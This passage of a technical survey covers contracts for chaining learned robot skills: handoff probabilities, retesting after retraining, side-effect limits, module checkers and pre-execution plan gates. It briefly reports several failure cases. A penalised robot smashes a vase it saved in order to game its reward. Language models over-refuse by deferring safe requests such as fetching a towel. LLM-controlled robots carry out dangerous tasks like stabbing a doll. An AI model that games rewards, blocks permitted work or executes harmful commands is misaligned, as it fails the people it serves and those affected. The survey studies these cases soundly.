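An earlier paper on the same method, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), requires each policy to reach its minimum success probability from every entry state. This solves the handoff problem because the place skill succeeds with at least the required probability from whatever state the grasp skill leaves. Multiplying the probabilities is then safe as long as the handoff state captures everything from the past that matters. The requirement is also much harder to verify, because random trials estimate an average. A skill that always fails from 1% of its starting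 states and succeeds from the rest has an average success rate of 99% but a worst case of zero.

Planners also multiply probabilities to choose between plans. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, approximates the chance that a sequence of skills succeeds by multiplying learned estimates for the individual skills, and searches for the sequence with the highest product. The estimates can be less accurate for ranking plans than for a guarantee, since errors that affect every plan equally do not change the order.

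### After a skill is retrained

Suppose engineers retrain the grasp skill, and the new version drops fewer pots but grips more handles from below. The place skill has not changed, but all 30 of its successes started from the old grips, so they no longer show how reliably it works in the chain.

Vin and colleagues say one advantage of working by components is that only the changed ones need new tests. This is true if the neighbouring skill's contract holds from every state the new skill can end in, but not if the contract's 95% guarantee is an average over the old skill's end states. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit each certificate to the model versions and mix of tasks it was based on.

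Retesting every chain after each update would take many trials. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied which tests to run again, using a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. The task has four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), and the researchers trained a separate network for each phase, in four versions. Replacing one network with another version for the same phase gave 48 possible updates.

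The usual software method of rerunning the tests that depend on changed files did not help. The training code was identical for all versions, so checking the code selected no tests, while checking the network weights selected all of them. Measuring how differently the robot moved with a new network also failed to identify the network that mattered most.

One reach network completed the task 88% of the time when it controlled the whole episode alone, while no other network exceeded 32%. Putting it into a chain raised the chain's success by 46 to 55 percentage points, and taking it out lowered success by 31 to 59 points. Chains with another reach network succeeded between 28% and 48% of the time, depending on the networks around it. On a door-opening task, a strong grasp network raised one chain from 0% to 83%, but a strong place network left the same chain at 0% because the robot failed before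 the place phase began.

Qin and colleagues then compared rules for accepting an update. They counted an update as a regression unless the new chain succeeded more often than the old one over the same 100 episodes, and 24 of the 48 updates were regressions.

| Rule for accepting an update | Correct decisions out of 48 | Regressions missed out of 24 | Chain tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two networks on their own | 36 | 11 | none |
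| Test the whole chain every time | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Compare the networks, and test the chain if they are within 10 points | 39 | 9 | 24 |

Testing the whole chain missed half of the regressions because the rule accepted drops of up to 5 points, while the standard for judging it counted any drop as a regression. With 30 episodes per test instead of 100, the same rule appeared much better and was right 87.5% of the time, against 64.6% for comparing the networks alone. At 30 episodes the success rate moves in steps of 3.3 points, so few measured drops were small enough for the rule to accept. The mixed rule made only three more correct decisions than full testing, which chance could explain, but it did beat running the same number of chain tests on randomly chosen updates.

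For language-model agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) connects such tests to contracts by passing an agent only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate reaches the probability in the contract. A drop must then show up in the number that the chain's bound depends on, but the method needs enough trials to tell a good version from a slightly worse one.

The peg-in-hole study is little help with this last problem, because most of its networks were very weak and the differences between them were huge. In a library of skills that each succeed 95% of the time, a retrained skill that falls to 90% causes twice as many of the chain's failures as before. Detecting that drop 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, takes about 340 independent episodes with each version.

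## Stating what a skill must leave unchanged

The grasp skill's contract guarantees that the pot will be in the gripper within 10 seconds and will tilt less than 10° on the way. Even if the skill met this guarantee in all of ten thousand trials, the arm's elbow could have turned the knob of the next burner in half of them, because the contract doesn't require the skill to leave the knob alone.

The gap also affects ordinary planning. If there was "clear space on the table" before the grasp, the planner treats that as still true afterward. This is only safe if the grasp skill leaves the table undisturbed, and the list of the skill's effects contains nothing about the table.

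### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969, when they tried to describe in logic how actions change the world. In their example, a person looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it. Their rules for the two actions did not let them prove that the call would go through, because the person might have lost the telephone while looking up the number. They had to add a premise stating what looking up a number leaves unchanged. With n actions and m facts, an engineer might need m × n such statements, so 20 skills in a kitchen described by 200 facts could take 4,000. McCarthy and Hayes called this difficulty the frame problem. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes it as an obstacle that early work on commonsense planning soon met.

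One solution they suggested was to list what an action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. STRIPS adopted this convention, and most planning languages have kept it. Computing long plans this way takes little computation, but the convention is only a rule for updating the planner's own record. If the record shows the knob unturned after the grasp, that is because nobody listed turning it as an effect, and the arm could still have hit it.

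In contract theory, by contrast, the guarantee "pot in the gripper" is the set of all runs in which the pot ends up there, including runs in which a glass ends up on the floor.

| Before the grasp | After it, if unlisted means unchanged | After it, if unlisted means unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pot on the burner | pot in the gripper | pot in the gripper |
| Table clear | table clear | table may be clear or not |
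| Glass next to the stove | glass next to the stove | glass could be anywhere |
| Burner on | burner on | burner may be on or off |

The middle column is convenient but may be false. If the planner used the right-hand column, which is safe, it could no longer establish most preconditions after one skill. To use the middle column safely, the planner needs each skill to guarantee that it leaves unlisted things unchanged, and engineers have to test that guarantee like any other.

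Current robot software often has no place to state what a skill must leave unchanged. *RegenHarness* (2026), a system in which an agent directs a robot's skills, defines an effect as a task-relevant change that someone can predict, observe and test. Moving a glass therefore counts as an effect only if the task is about the glass.

### Listing what a skill may change

Programmers already write this kind of guarantee. ACSL, a language for specifying C programs, has an "assigns" clause. For a function that adds one to the number stored at address p, the clause "assigns *p" means that the function changes no other memory. One short line covers the whole memory. The equivalent for a skill is a list M of the variables it may change, with the guarantee

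x(end) = x(start) for every variable x outside M

For the grasp skill, M contains the arm, the gripper and the pot but not the burner, so the contract now guarantees that a lit burner stays lit. This helps with the original soup failure because the grasp row now contradicts the planner's assumption of "burner off", whereas before it only failed to support it.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, shows how to reason with such guarantees. It writes {P} C {Q} when program C, started where P is true, ends where Q is true. Its frame rule is

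if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The star means the two conditions describe separate parts of memory. Once an engineer has proved what a program does to the memory it uses, any fact R about the rest of memory still holds after the program runs, without further proof, provided the program does not assign to any variable that appears in R.

In a kitchen, physical distance can serve the same purpose as the star in separation logic. Let V be the space that the arm and the pot pass through. The grasp skill's contract can guarantee that the arm and the pot stay inside V, and assume that nothing else is in V or touches anything in it. The skill then can't move objects outside V by contact, so the contract doesn't have to list them. The camera module has to check the assumption, which is easily violated in a kitchen. For example, a lid resting partly on the pot and partly on the next pan will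 fall when the arm moves the pot. Computer memory doesn't have this problem, because writing to one address never changes the one next to it.

Exact equality is also too strict for a robot, since setting a pot down firmly moves the cutlery. In practice the guarantee would allow each outside variable to change within a small tolerance.

### Limits throughout the motion

A comparison of start and end misses a glass that the arm knocks over and sets upright again. Guarantees about the motion itself use the "always" operator:

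□ (contact force ≤ F and pot tilt ≤ θ and distance to any person ≥ d)

The 10° tilt limit in the grasp skill's contract already restricts what the skill may change. A force limit would stop the skill from slamming the pot against the stove.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 vision-language-action models against eight limits written in signal temporal logic. For example, contact forces had to stay within 200 N, objects outside the task could move at most 5 mm, and a carried object could tilt at most 15°. On simulated tabletop tasks, the 15 models that succeeded more than 90% of the time still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of their runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs broke at least one. Nearly half of the successful runs broke a limit both for the most successful kitchen model, which completed 81.9% of its runs, and for another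 that completed 43.1%.

Both kinds of guarantee are necessary because some violations are brief and others persist. A typical excess of force ended within 0.05 seconds on the tabletop and 0.2 seconds in the kitchen, so a check of the final state would miss it. Objects that the robot pushed aside stayed displaced, typically for more than two seconds in the recordings, and a list of permitted changes would catch them.

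The percentages depend heavily on where the limits are set. With a force limit of 100 N, the average share of unsafe successes in the kitchen rises from 45.9% to 71.1%, and at 500 N it falls to 25.5%. The contact forces also depend partly on the simulator. On a real arm, with only two of the eight limits scored from video, Fan and colleagues found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successes.

A limit also has to fit the task. Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, so the benchmark drops the tilt limit for that task. But it drops the limit for the whole episode, including parts of the motion where the limit would make sense. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every model broke some limit. Either the task is impossible within the limits or all the models are clumsy at it, and the results don't show which. An engineer who wrote such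 a limit into a contract might be requiring a skill that nobody can build.

Those simulations cover neither heat nor real spills. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every simulated object a "health" of 100, which drops when contact force, temperature or the amount of liquid on the object exceeds a threshold. For heat, the loss at each time step is

Λ · (T − T_hot) whenever the temperature T is above T_hot

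where T_hot is the highest temperature the object tolerates and Λ sets how quickly it suffers beyond that. They ran a model called GR00T, without training it further for these tasks, 30 times on each task.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 88% | 8% |
| Turn on the microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open the microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
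| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

A contract that listed only "burner on" as an effect would accept the 88%.

Distance to people needs more care because a skill cannot guarantee it alone. A resident can walk up to a stationary arm. The contract can assume a top speed for people, as Damera and colleagues did for the worker in the warehouse, or it can guarantee something the arm controls, such as moving slower than 0.1 m/s whenever the reported distance is below half a metre. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of 66 simulated scenarios, was built around the observation that current models may complete a task while striking a bystander or brushing against a hot surface.

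### Duties that outlast a skill

A lit burner breaks no limit, and the switch skill is supposed to change it. The danger lies in what has to happen later:

□ (burner on → ◇[0,600 s] burner off)

The burner must never stay on for more than ten minutes at a time. The switch skill finishes in five seconds, so it cannot enforce this limit itself. Its contract must therefore name a component that takes over enforcement, and that component's guarantee must include the limit. Otherwise, every contract could hold after the skill ends even though no component is responsible for turning the burner off.

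If the stove has a timer, the timer is a better choice than the language planner to take over turning the burner off, because it needs neither a free gripper nor a memory of the plan. The planner is the obvious candidate, since its contract already promises "burner off" within ten minutes. But the switch skill assumes an empty gripper, so the robot cannot turn the burner off while it holds the pot. If the planner is to move the pot off the heat first, it has to allow 10 seconds for the grasp, 15 for placing the pot and 5 for the switch, so it must start the grasp no later than 570 seconds after the burner came on. Starting that late leaves no time for a second attempt, and if the place skill gets stuck, the robot is left holding the pot with the burner still lit. The planner can also lose the duty by starting a new plan from a fresh prompt that doesn't mention the burner.

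*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable formulas for duties that an event triggers. Every object the robot releases must eventually settle, without rolling or falling. If the arm hits a door or drawer, it must retract and then return the mechanism to a safe state. After contact with raw food, it must touch nothing clean until it has been sanitised, a rule that addresses the most common latent failure in the *SIMMER* cooking plans. These formulas apply to the recording of a whole task, so "eventually" means before the recording ends, and they don't need to specify who inherits a duty. When skills run one after another, the contract must give each duty a deadline in clock time and specify who is responsible for it. Some plan checkers, such as SafeGate, treat harmful after-effects as a separate category.

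### Small shifts that add up

Suppose every skill may shift any object outside its list by up to 2 cm, and a glass stands 10 cm from the edge of the table. After five skills the glass may be right at the edge, and during the sixth it can fall. All six skills have kept their contracts. If skill i may shift the glass by εᵢ, the sequence may shift it by

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

so a guarantee about change gets weaker with every skill in the plan. A smaller tolerance only delays the problem. At the 5 mm that Fan and colleagues allow, the glass could reach the edge after 20 tasks, which a household robot might do before lunch.

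The remedy is to limit the glass's position instead of its movement, for example by requiring that the glass always be at least 4 cm from the edge (condition K). If every skill may assume K when it starts and must keep it true, K is an inductive invariant and stays true through any number of skills. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that act through software tools, and requires it of idle periods as well as of the tools. In the kitchen, someone or something therefore has to watch the glass between skills too, because a resident can also push it.

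Adding K to the old contract is not enough, because a skill that may shift the glass by 2 cm can start with it at 5 cm and leave it at 3 cm. If the skill instead assumes at least 6 cm, it can guarantee at least 4 cm, but the next skill's assumption may then be false. Either the skill has to behave differently near the limit, for example by choosing a path that avoids the glass, or the planner has to call a tidying skill that moves the glass back to 10 cm. With these numbers, the planner would have to call the tidying skill after every three skills.

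Damage accumulates in the same way. A minimum for an object's remaining health, like the 95 that Balaji and colleagues use in several experiments, is an absolute limit like K, provided the health value carries over from one skill to the next.

### Penalties instead of lists

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to avoid lists altogether by subtracting a penalty for side effects from the robot's reward. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an action for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Moving a glass costs little, since the robot can move it back, but breaking it puts every state with a whole glass out of reach. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that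 change how well it could pursue them, in either direction:

penalty ∝ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the expected return on auxiliary goal i after the action.

Krakovna had also pointed out that a poorly designed penalty can backfire. Suppose a robot is rewarded for saving a vase that would otherwise break, and penalized for any difference from what would have happened without the robot. It can save the vase, collect the reward, and then smash the vase to bring the difference back to zero.

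Newer work applies penalties to skills directly. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, train skills that each control a few target variables. They define the side effects of a skill as the expected number of other variables that differ between its start and its end:

E[number of variables j outside the targets with xⱼ(end) ≠ xⱼ(start)]

During training, the skill receives a reward for controlling its target variables and a penalty that grows with the change in other variables. The penalty expresses the list of permitted changes as a number, which is zero exactly when the skill makes no others.

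An earlier method, DUSDi, trained skills so that the non-target variables would carry no information about which skill had run. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that skills can meet this objective and still change those variables. In their example, if every skill makes a gripper knock over a cup of coffee, the cup's state carries no information about which skill ran.

The comparison used three small grid worlds, with 16 skills per method. In the first, an agent collects tools from four rooms. Adding the focused reward to three existing training algorithms multiplied a measure of how many states the agent could reach by 5.3, 2.7 and 3.0. DUSDi did about as well there, because that world has no penalty for side effects.

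In the second world, the agent gathers resources among plants, which it destroys if it walks over them. Colaço Carr and colleagues rewarded it for gathering everything and reaching a corner, and left the plants out of the reward. Agents with focused skills still spared the plants, while agents with the other skills destroyed plants while earning the reward. In the third world, the agent had to cross mud to collect a treasure while tracking mud onto fewer than five cells. Across 50 training runs per method, only the agents with focused skills succeeded. Without the penalty, they failed too, and a very strong penalty made them slightly worse.

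With the focused skills, the agent often fetched an object and walked back to where it had started, because its own position was one of the variables to preserve. Going back would take a robot arm extra time, but it might make handoffs easier, because each skill would start from a familiar pose.

These small worlds are described by four to six variables whose exact values are available to the program. One of the variables in the mud world is the number of muddy cells. If the designers had not thought to include it, the agent would not have been penalized for tracking mud across the floor.

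Penalties have also worked on simulated robots. Balaji and colleagues subtracted each step's damage from the reward while retraining a policy that moves a cup of water, and the share of safe successes rose from 20% to 100%. For a policy that shelves a cereal box next to fragile objects, the share rose only from 13% to 33%. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successful runs from the same starting state and trained a model to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

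A penalty makes side effects rarer but guarantees nothing, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. The engineer still has to count how often the finished skill disturbs something, just as they count dropped pots.

### What a short list still misses

Nobody can list every object in a kitchen, let alone everything that could happen to each one, so the usual approach is to list the few changes a skill may make and forbid the rest. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued for this in his 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase*, reasoning that a gap in a list of permitted changes makes the robot miss an opportunity, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden changes can let it break a vase. His agent crossed 100 random grid worlds without side effects at moderate levels of sensor noise, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases.

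A permitted list, if applied strictly, can rule out every way of doing the task. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of a home into free, locked and unknown ones, and their robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. To limit its questions, it asks only about features that some best plan would change. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a room with doors, boxes and a carpet. Four unknown features are relevant, but the robot never needs to ask about a third box or the door to the outside, because no best plan changes them. A soup robot could ask in the same way whether it may move the glass, and the answer would go into the place skill's list.

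This works well for glasses, knobs and doors, and engineers should write permitted lists for them. It works less well for crumbs, because "everything else stays the same" covers only the variables in the robot's description of the kitchen, and crumbs rarely have one. The engineer hoped to avoid writing a long list, but still needs one of the things the robot keeps track of. Balaji and colleagues have a similar problem, since somebody has to set the damage thresholds for each object by hand, although they expect language models to take over much of that work.

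Turner listed other gaps in his method. It would not penalize passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the drive still looks like a drive. It also discounts changes that look like sensor noise, so a change that happens slowly enough goes unpenalized.

Changes that people make in reaction to the robot are harder still to specify. Suppose a resident sees the arm swing round with a pot of hot soup, jumps back and knocks over a chair. The arm touched nothing outside its list. If the robot is penalised for the chair anyway, it has a reason to stop people from moving things, a fault that Turner calls clinginess. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing does not help, since the resident would not have jumped. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting* notes that when a robot builds a house, somebody sees a robot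 building a house, and it is unclear how to formalise that effect. A contract can limit how fast the arm approaches a person, which makes a fright less likely. It can also require a model to review any action that the robot cannot undo before the robot takes it.

Heat needs its own condition because the damage can appear after a skill ends. Suppose the place skill puts a hot pot on a wooden table. When the skill ends, everything outside the list of things it may change is as it was, but a minute later a scorch mark appears. Comparing the kitchen before and after the skill would not reveal this problem. An engineer who anticipates it can require a trivet on the table before the skill starts, or require the planner to have the pot off the bare wood within 10 seconds.

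## Checking plans and modules against contracts before the robot moves

A program can compare written contracts before the robot moves, when mistakes cannot yet cause physical damage. It can look for modules that do not fit together, for example because a grasp skill needs a sensor the robot lacks. It can also look for a plan that calls the right modules but leads to a forbidden state, such as a lit burner with no pot on it.

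### What a module declares

Robot software often comes as modules that different teams publish separately. ROS checks that the messages between two modules have the same type, but this leaves a lot unchecked, including which coordinate frame a position uses. In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a service robot whose grasp module gives the object's position relative to the robot's base, while its handover module expects a position relative to the camera. Both positions are three numbers in metres, so the types match. When the researchers reproduced such a mismatch in ROS 2, the target was 1.30 m from where it should have been.

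Their remedy is a six-part contract for each embodied capability module (ECM), a packaged ability such as navigation or grasping.

| Part | What it states | Example for a grasp module |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | data in and out, with units and coordinate frames | object position in metres, relative to the robot's base |
| Behaviour | preconditions, effects, and conditions that hold throughout | gripper open and object within 1 m; afterwards, object held |
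| Resources | sensors, motors, computing power, and anything the module must have to itself | wrist camera, 4 GB of GPU memory, sole use of the gripper |
| Permissions | what the module needs authority to do | work within 0.5 m of a person |
| Recovery | how the module fails and what it does next | up to three attempts, then a person takes over |
| Version | changes since the last release, and which other modules it needs | arm driver 3.0 or later |

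Most of these entries are assumptions or guarantees in the usual sense. The resources, permissions and preconditions are the module's assumptions, and the effects and recovery behaviour are its guarantees.

The version part matters most in Qin and colleagues' example of an upgrade. Version 1.0 of a grasp module chooses its grip with hand-written rules and retries a failed grasp in the same pose with more force. Version 2.0 uses a learned planner. It accepts the same data, so it could pass as a minor release under ordinary version numbering. But it needs a GPU, which the robot may not have free, and it tries a different pose after a failure. In a kitchen, the old retry would stay in the space the arm had already entered safely, while the new one could come in from the side where the glass stands.

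In contract terms, version 2.0 does not refine version 1.0, because it assumes more and no longer guarantees the same retry. Qin and colleagues therefore count such a change as a major release even though the data format is identical. Under their rules, a minor release may lower but not raise a module's resource requirements.

Their checker compares the declared fields when someone installs a module, connects it to another or upgrades it. A further check at call time tests conditions that depend on the current state of the world. The checker compares neighbouring modules pair by pair and then tests a few limits on the whole chain, such as total delay, but it does not compute a composition in the sense of contract theory. It also takes every declaration as true, so a module that understates its needs will pass.

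### Testing the module check on documented bugs

Qin and colleagues tested the checker on bugs that other people had reported. They started with ROBUST, a collection of 221 reproduced bugs in ROS 1 systems, and kept the 32 in which modules failed to fit together in a way that an interface could show. They added 16 bugs from public reports about ROS 2. For each bug, they reconstructed the modules' contracts from the published interfaces and ran the checker, whose code they had frozen beforehand. They counted a rejection only if it was for the right reason.

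The checker predicted 10 of the 32 ROS 1 bugs and 10 of the 16 ROS 2 bugs. The strongest existing check predicted 2 of the ROS 1 bugs and 3 of the ROS 2 bugs. It compares message types and delivery settings, such as whether lost messages must be sent again. A check based only on version numbers predicted at most 19% of the bugs in each set.

The six parts contributed very unequally. Some bugs count under more than one part.

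| Part | Bugs predicted | Did it add to existing checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 2 of 4 in ROS 2 | yes, existing checks found neither |
| Version | 6 of 18 in ROS 1, 5 of 7 in ROS 2 | yes, for renamed, moved or removed items |
| Signature | 4 of 14 in ROS 1, 0 of 5 in ROS 2 | partly |
| Behaviour | 0 of 8 in ROS 1, 3 of 6 in ROS 2 | no, ROS 2 already catches the same three |
| Recovery | 0 of 2 in ROS 2 | no |
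| Permissions | no documented bugs to test | unknown |

In one of the resource bugs, two programs sent speed commands to the same wheels. When Qin and colleagues reproduced it in simulation, the robot advanced 0.37 to 0.77 m in four seconds with one program in control, and 0.02 to 0.08 m in the same time with both. Type checking cannot catch this bug because both programs send valid commands.

For learned skills, the behaviour result matters most, because that part of the contract holds the preconditions and effects. But all three bugs it predicted were mismatched delivery settings, which ROS 2 rejects on its own, and it has not yet predicted a broken precondition. The tested modules were mostly drivers and standard ROS packages, whose interfaces someone had written down. No published interface lists the grip angles from which a learned place skill succeeds, so the checker would have nothing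 to compare until trials supplied them.

To make sure the checker was not predicting bugs simply by rejecting everything, Qin and colleagues made a corrected copy of each of the 16 ROS 2 combinations, and the checker accepted all of them. This is weak evidence because they had corrected the field that the checker tests. They then tested the developers' published fixes for six bugs. The checker accepted five and wrongly rejected the sixth. It could detect that a module used a function whose form had changed, but not that the developers had already updated the module to match.

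The researchers reconstructed the contracts themselves, already knowing the bugs, so they could have unintentionally written the answer into a contract. As a safeguard, they had an AI agent rederive the relevant fields for every successful prediction without telling it that there was a bug. They withdrew some successes after seeing the agent's results, which lowered the ROS 2 figure from 71% to 62%. The 20 remaining predictions all held up. No second team has yet repeated the reconstruction.

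Writing a contract does not seem to take long. One co-author who had not worked on the checker wrote a complete contract for a precision grasp in 24 minutes, though this was a single session by someone inside the project.

### Handing the contracts to the planner

A language planner can respect only the contracts it has access to. Usually a person copies the list of skills into the prompt, which fails when that person does not know what the robot can do. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, have the robot supply the list itself. A coding agent queries a server on the robot for three things:

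- the skills, with their parameters
- the control structures it may use, such as "try this, and if it fails, try that"
- optional templates for common tasks, such as searching several places for an object

The agent then writes a behaviour tree, a program that arranges skill calls in branches and specifies what happens when one fails. The robot checks the tree before running it. If the tree calls a skill that does not exist or passes the wrong kind of parameter, the robot returns the error and the agent tries again.

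The templates helped the weaker model most. On 60 simulated household tasks, Gemma 4, a small open model, succeeded on 50% without templates and 83% with them, while Sonnet 4.6 improved from 93% to 97%. On a real robot with 14 tasks, templates made little difference. The study did not include a version without the skill list, so it does not show how much the list helps.

Without templates, 85% of Gemma's first trees passed the robot's check, but only 50% completed the task. In 22 of the 60 tasks, the tree passed and then failed while running, typically because of a logic error such as grasping an object when the gripper was already full. The check confirmed that the grasp skill existed and that its parameters had the right type, but it did not follow the plan to determine whether the gripper would be empty at that point.

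The check also cannot detect that a valid plan is for the wrong task. Salfity and colleagues made ten requests that the robot had no skills for, and the agent declined only five to seven of them, depending on the model and robot. Asked to call the elevator, for instance, it could produce a tree that drove to the elevator and waited, using only skills in the contract.

### Running through a plan before executing it

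SafeGate follows a plan step by step before the robot executes it. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. It has six stages:

1. A language model lists the hazards of a command. It considers the command alone, then the room, then the person the robot is serving, and at each level it looks for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational, and harmful consequences that appear afterwards. It also lists important facts that it does not have, such as the person's age.
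2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that a person has written. A template contains the conditions that prevent the hazard, with gaps for the objects involved.
3. A fixed set of rules authorises the command, rejects it or defers it. The rules reject severe hazards that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. They defer when an important fact is missing, or when a hazard has no template.
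4. For an authorised command, SafeGate fills in the templates to produce a contract, and a planner writes a plan with the contract in its prompt.
5. A program runs through the plan symbolically, updating a list of facts after each action and checking the contract in every state.
6. A runtime monitor checks the contract again while the robot acts.

The contract consists of invariants, guards and abort conditions. Let s₀ be the starting state and sᵢ the state after action i. The plan passes if

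- every invariant is true in every state sᵢ
- every guard is true in sᵢ₋₁ whenever action i is of the kind that the guard covers
- no abort condition is true in any state sᵢ

An invariant is a condition that must always hold, and a guard is a precondition. An abort condition describes a danger, so its negation is another invariant. Abort conditions and invariants differ only at runtime, when the monitor checks abort conditions before and after each action but checks invariants only afterward.

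To see what a symbolic run can find in the soup plan, suppose the contract contains the invariant "a burner is on only while a pot stands on it".

| Action | Burner | Pot | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | off | on the burner | true |
| Switch the burner on | on | on the burner | true |
| Wait five minutes | on | on the burner | true |
| Take the pot off the heat | on | in the gripper | false |

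The run stops at the grasp. SafeGate returns the step and the condition that failed. The planner can then repair the plan by switching the burner off before it lifts the pot, while the gripper is still empty. If several repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the command. With the guard "gripper empty", the same method would have found Gemma's grasps with a full gripper.

### What the tests of SafeGate cover

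Obi and colleagues wrote 230 commands for robots that assist people, move around or handle objects. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands or plans against constraints, and with two language models that judged each command from a single prompt. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
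|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | cannot defer |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |

The single-prompt models avoided unsafe commands but also deferred many safe ones. GPT-4o deferred nearly half of the safe commands, including ordinary requests such as bringing a towel from a shelf. SafeGate, using the same model, separated safe from unsafe commands much better, which suggests that its structured list of hazards and fixed rules caused the improvement. Its lead over SELP on safe commands could be due to chance, but its lead on unsafe ones is large.

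None of the 100 unsafe commands was accepted, which puts the true acceptance rate for similar commands below about 3% at 95% confidence. The researchers wrote both the commands and the first set of hazard templates, so the library may fit this benchmark better than it would fit an unfamiliar kitchen.

SafeGate is weakest on ambiguous commands, deferring only 28% of them. For example, when told to "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", it should ask what is in the bottle. The 0% figure excludes the ambiguous commands that SafeGate authorised.

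The benchmark also covers only the first three stages, so it doesn't test the contract, the symbolic run or the monitor. Neither does a second test with 30 scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. All 30 scenes were hazardous: ten because of a combination of harmless things, ten because of missing information, and ten because of the state the robot would leave behind. SafeGate stopped every command before any plan ran, while RoboGuard let 28 through, and SELP let through all ten with missing information. A system that refused every command would have matched SafeGate's score. Only the experiments on a real robot test the contracts themselves, and Obi and colleagues describe those results without success rates or counts.

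GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were already old models in 2026. Newer models would probably write better hazard lists, but a gate is still needed. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots. The researchers repeatedly asked for five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials they recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, gives 97% as the highest rate at which models carried out the dangerous tasks. A rule enforced outside the model can reject a command whether or not the model would refuse it.

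### Revising a skill when its plans fail

When a plan fails SafeGate's symbolic run, the planner rewrites that one plan, and the next plan may contain the same mistake. VASO, by Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SkillWrapper, revises the description of the skill so that later plans improve as well. The "skill" here is a text that a language model writes, not a trained network. It contains a rule in temporal logic, a template for plans, and code that translates the robot's states and commands into predicates. Skills must also obey general rules, such as this one for a wheeled robot:

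□ (person observed → ○ stop)

The circle means "at the next step", so the robot must stop one step after it observes a person.

VASO uses a model checker, a program that searches all possible runs of a finite model for one that breaks a formula. VASO first tests whether the skill's own rule can be true together with the general rules. The test passed for 89% of newly written skills, and for 97% after one revision. The planner then writes a plan from the template, and the model checker tests the plan. If it finds a run that breaks a rule, VASO turns the result into a sentence of feedback, and the language model revises the skill. The models' weights stay the same.

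On the wheeled robot and a quadcopter, the skills reached 97.2% compliance with the rules after being revised using fewer than 100 plans. An earlier method that applied the same kind of feedback to an ordinary prompt levelled off near 85%. With four of the revised skills, plans for new requests satisfied 92% to 100% of the rules and completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

Compliance here is the share of rules a plan satisfies, averaged over plans. The list for the wheeled robot has five rules, so an average of 97.2% could mean that one plan in seven breaks a rule. The model checker can reject those plans before the robot moves, and the robot then has to plan again.

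### When one model writes both the plan and the check

In SafeGate and VASO, a language model contributes to both the plan and the check, so one misunderstanding can affect both. SafeGate's rules for accepting a command are fixed, but they operate on a list of hazards that a language model wrote. If the model overlooks a hazard, SafeGate selects no template for it, so the contract lacks the condition and the symbolic run does not test it.

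The soup plan can fail in the same way. The run caught the mistake only because the last row of the table listed the burner as still on. If a language model had filled in that row and had read "take the pot off the heat" as the end of cooking, it would have written "off". The plan would then have passed, and the robot would have left the burner on.

In VASO, the weak point is the code that translates states into predicates. If that code reports "stop" while the wheels are still turning, the model checker's proof does not apply to the real robot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this code is AI-written and unverified, and that an error in it can void the guarantee. Skills with generated translations did about as well as skills with hand-written ones, but an average score would not reveal a single wrong translation.

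A rule can also be wrong as written. One of the skill-specific rules that Yang and colleagues list is

◇ obstacle observed → (turn left or turn right)

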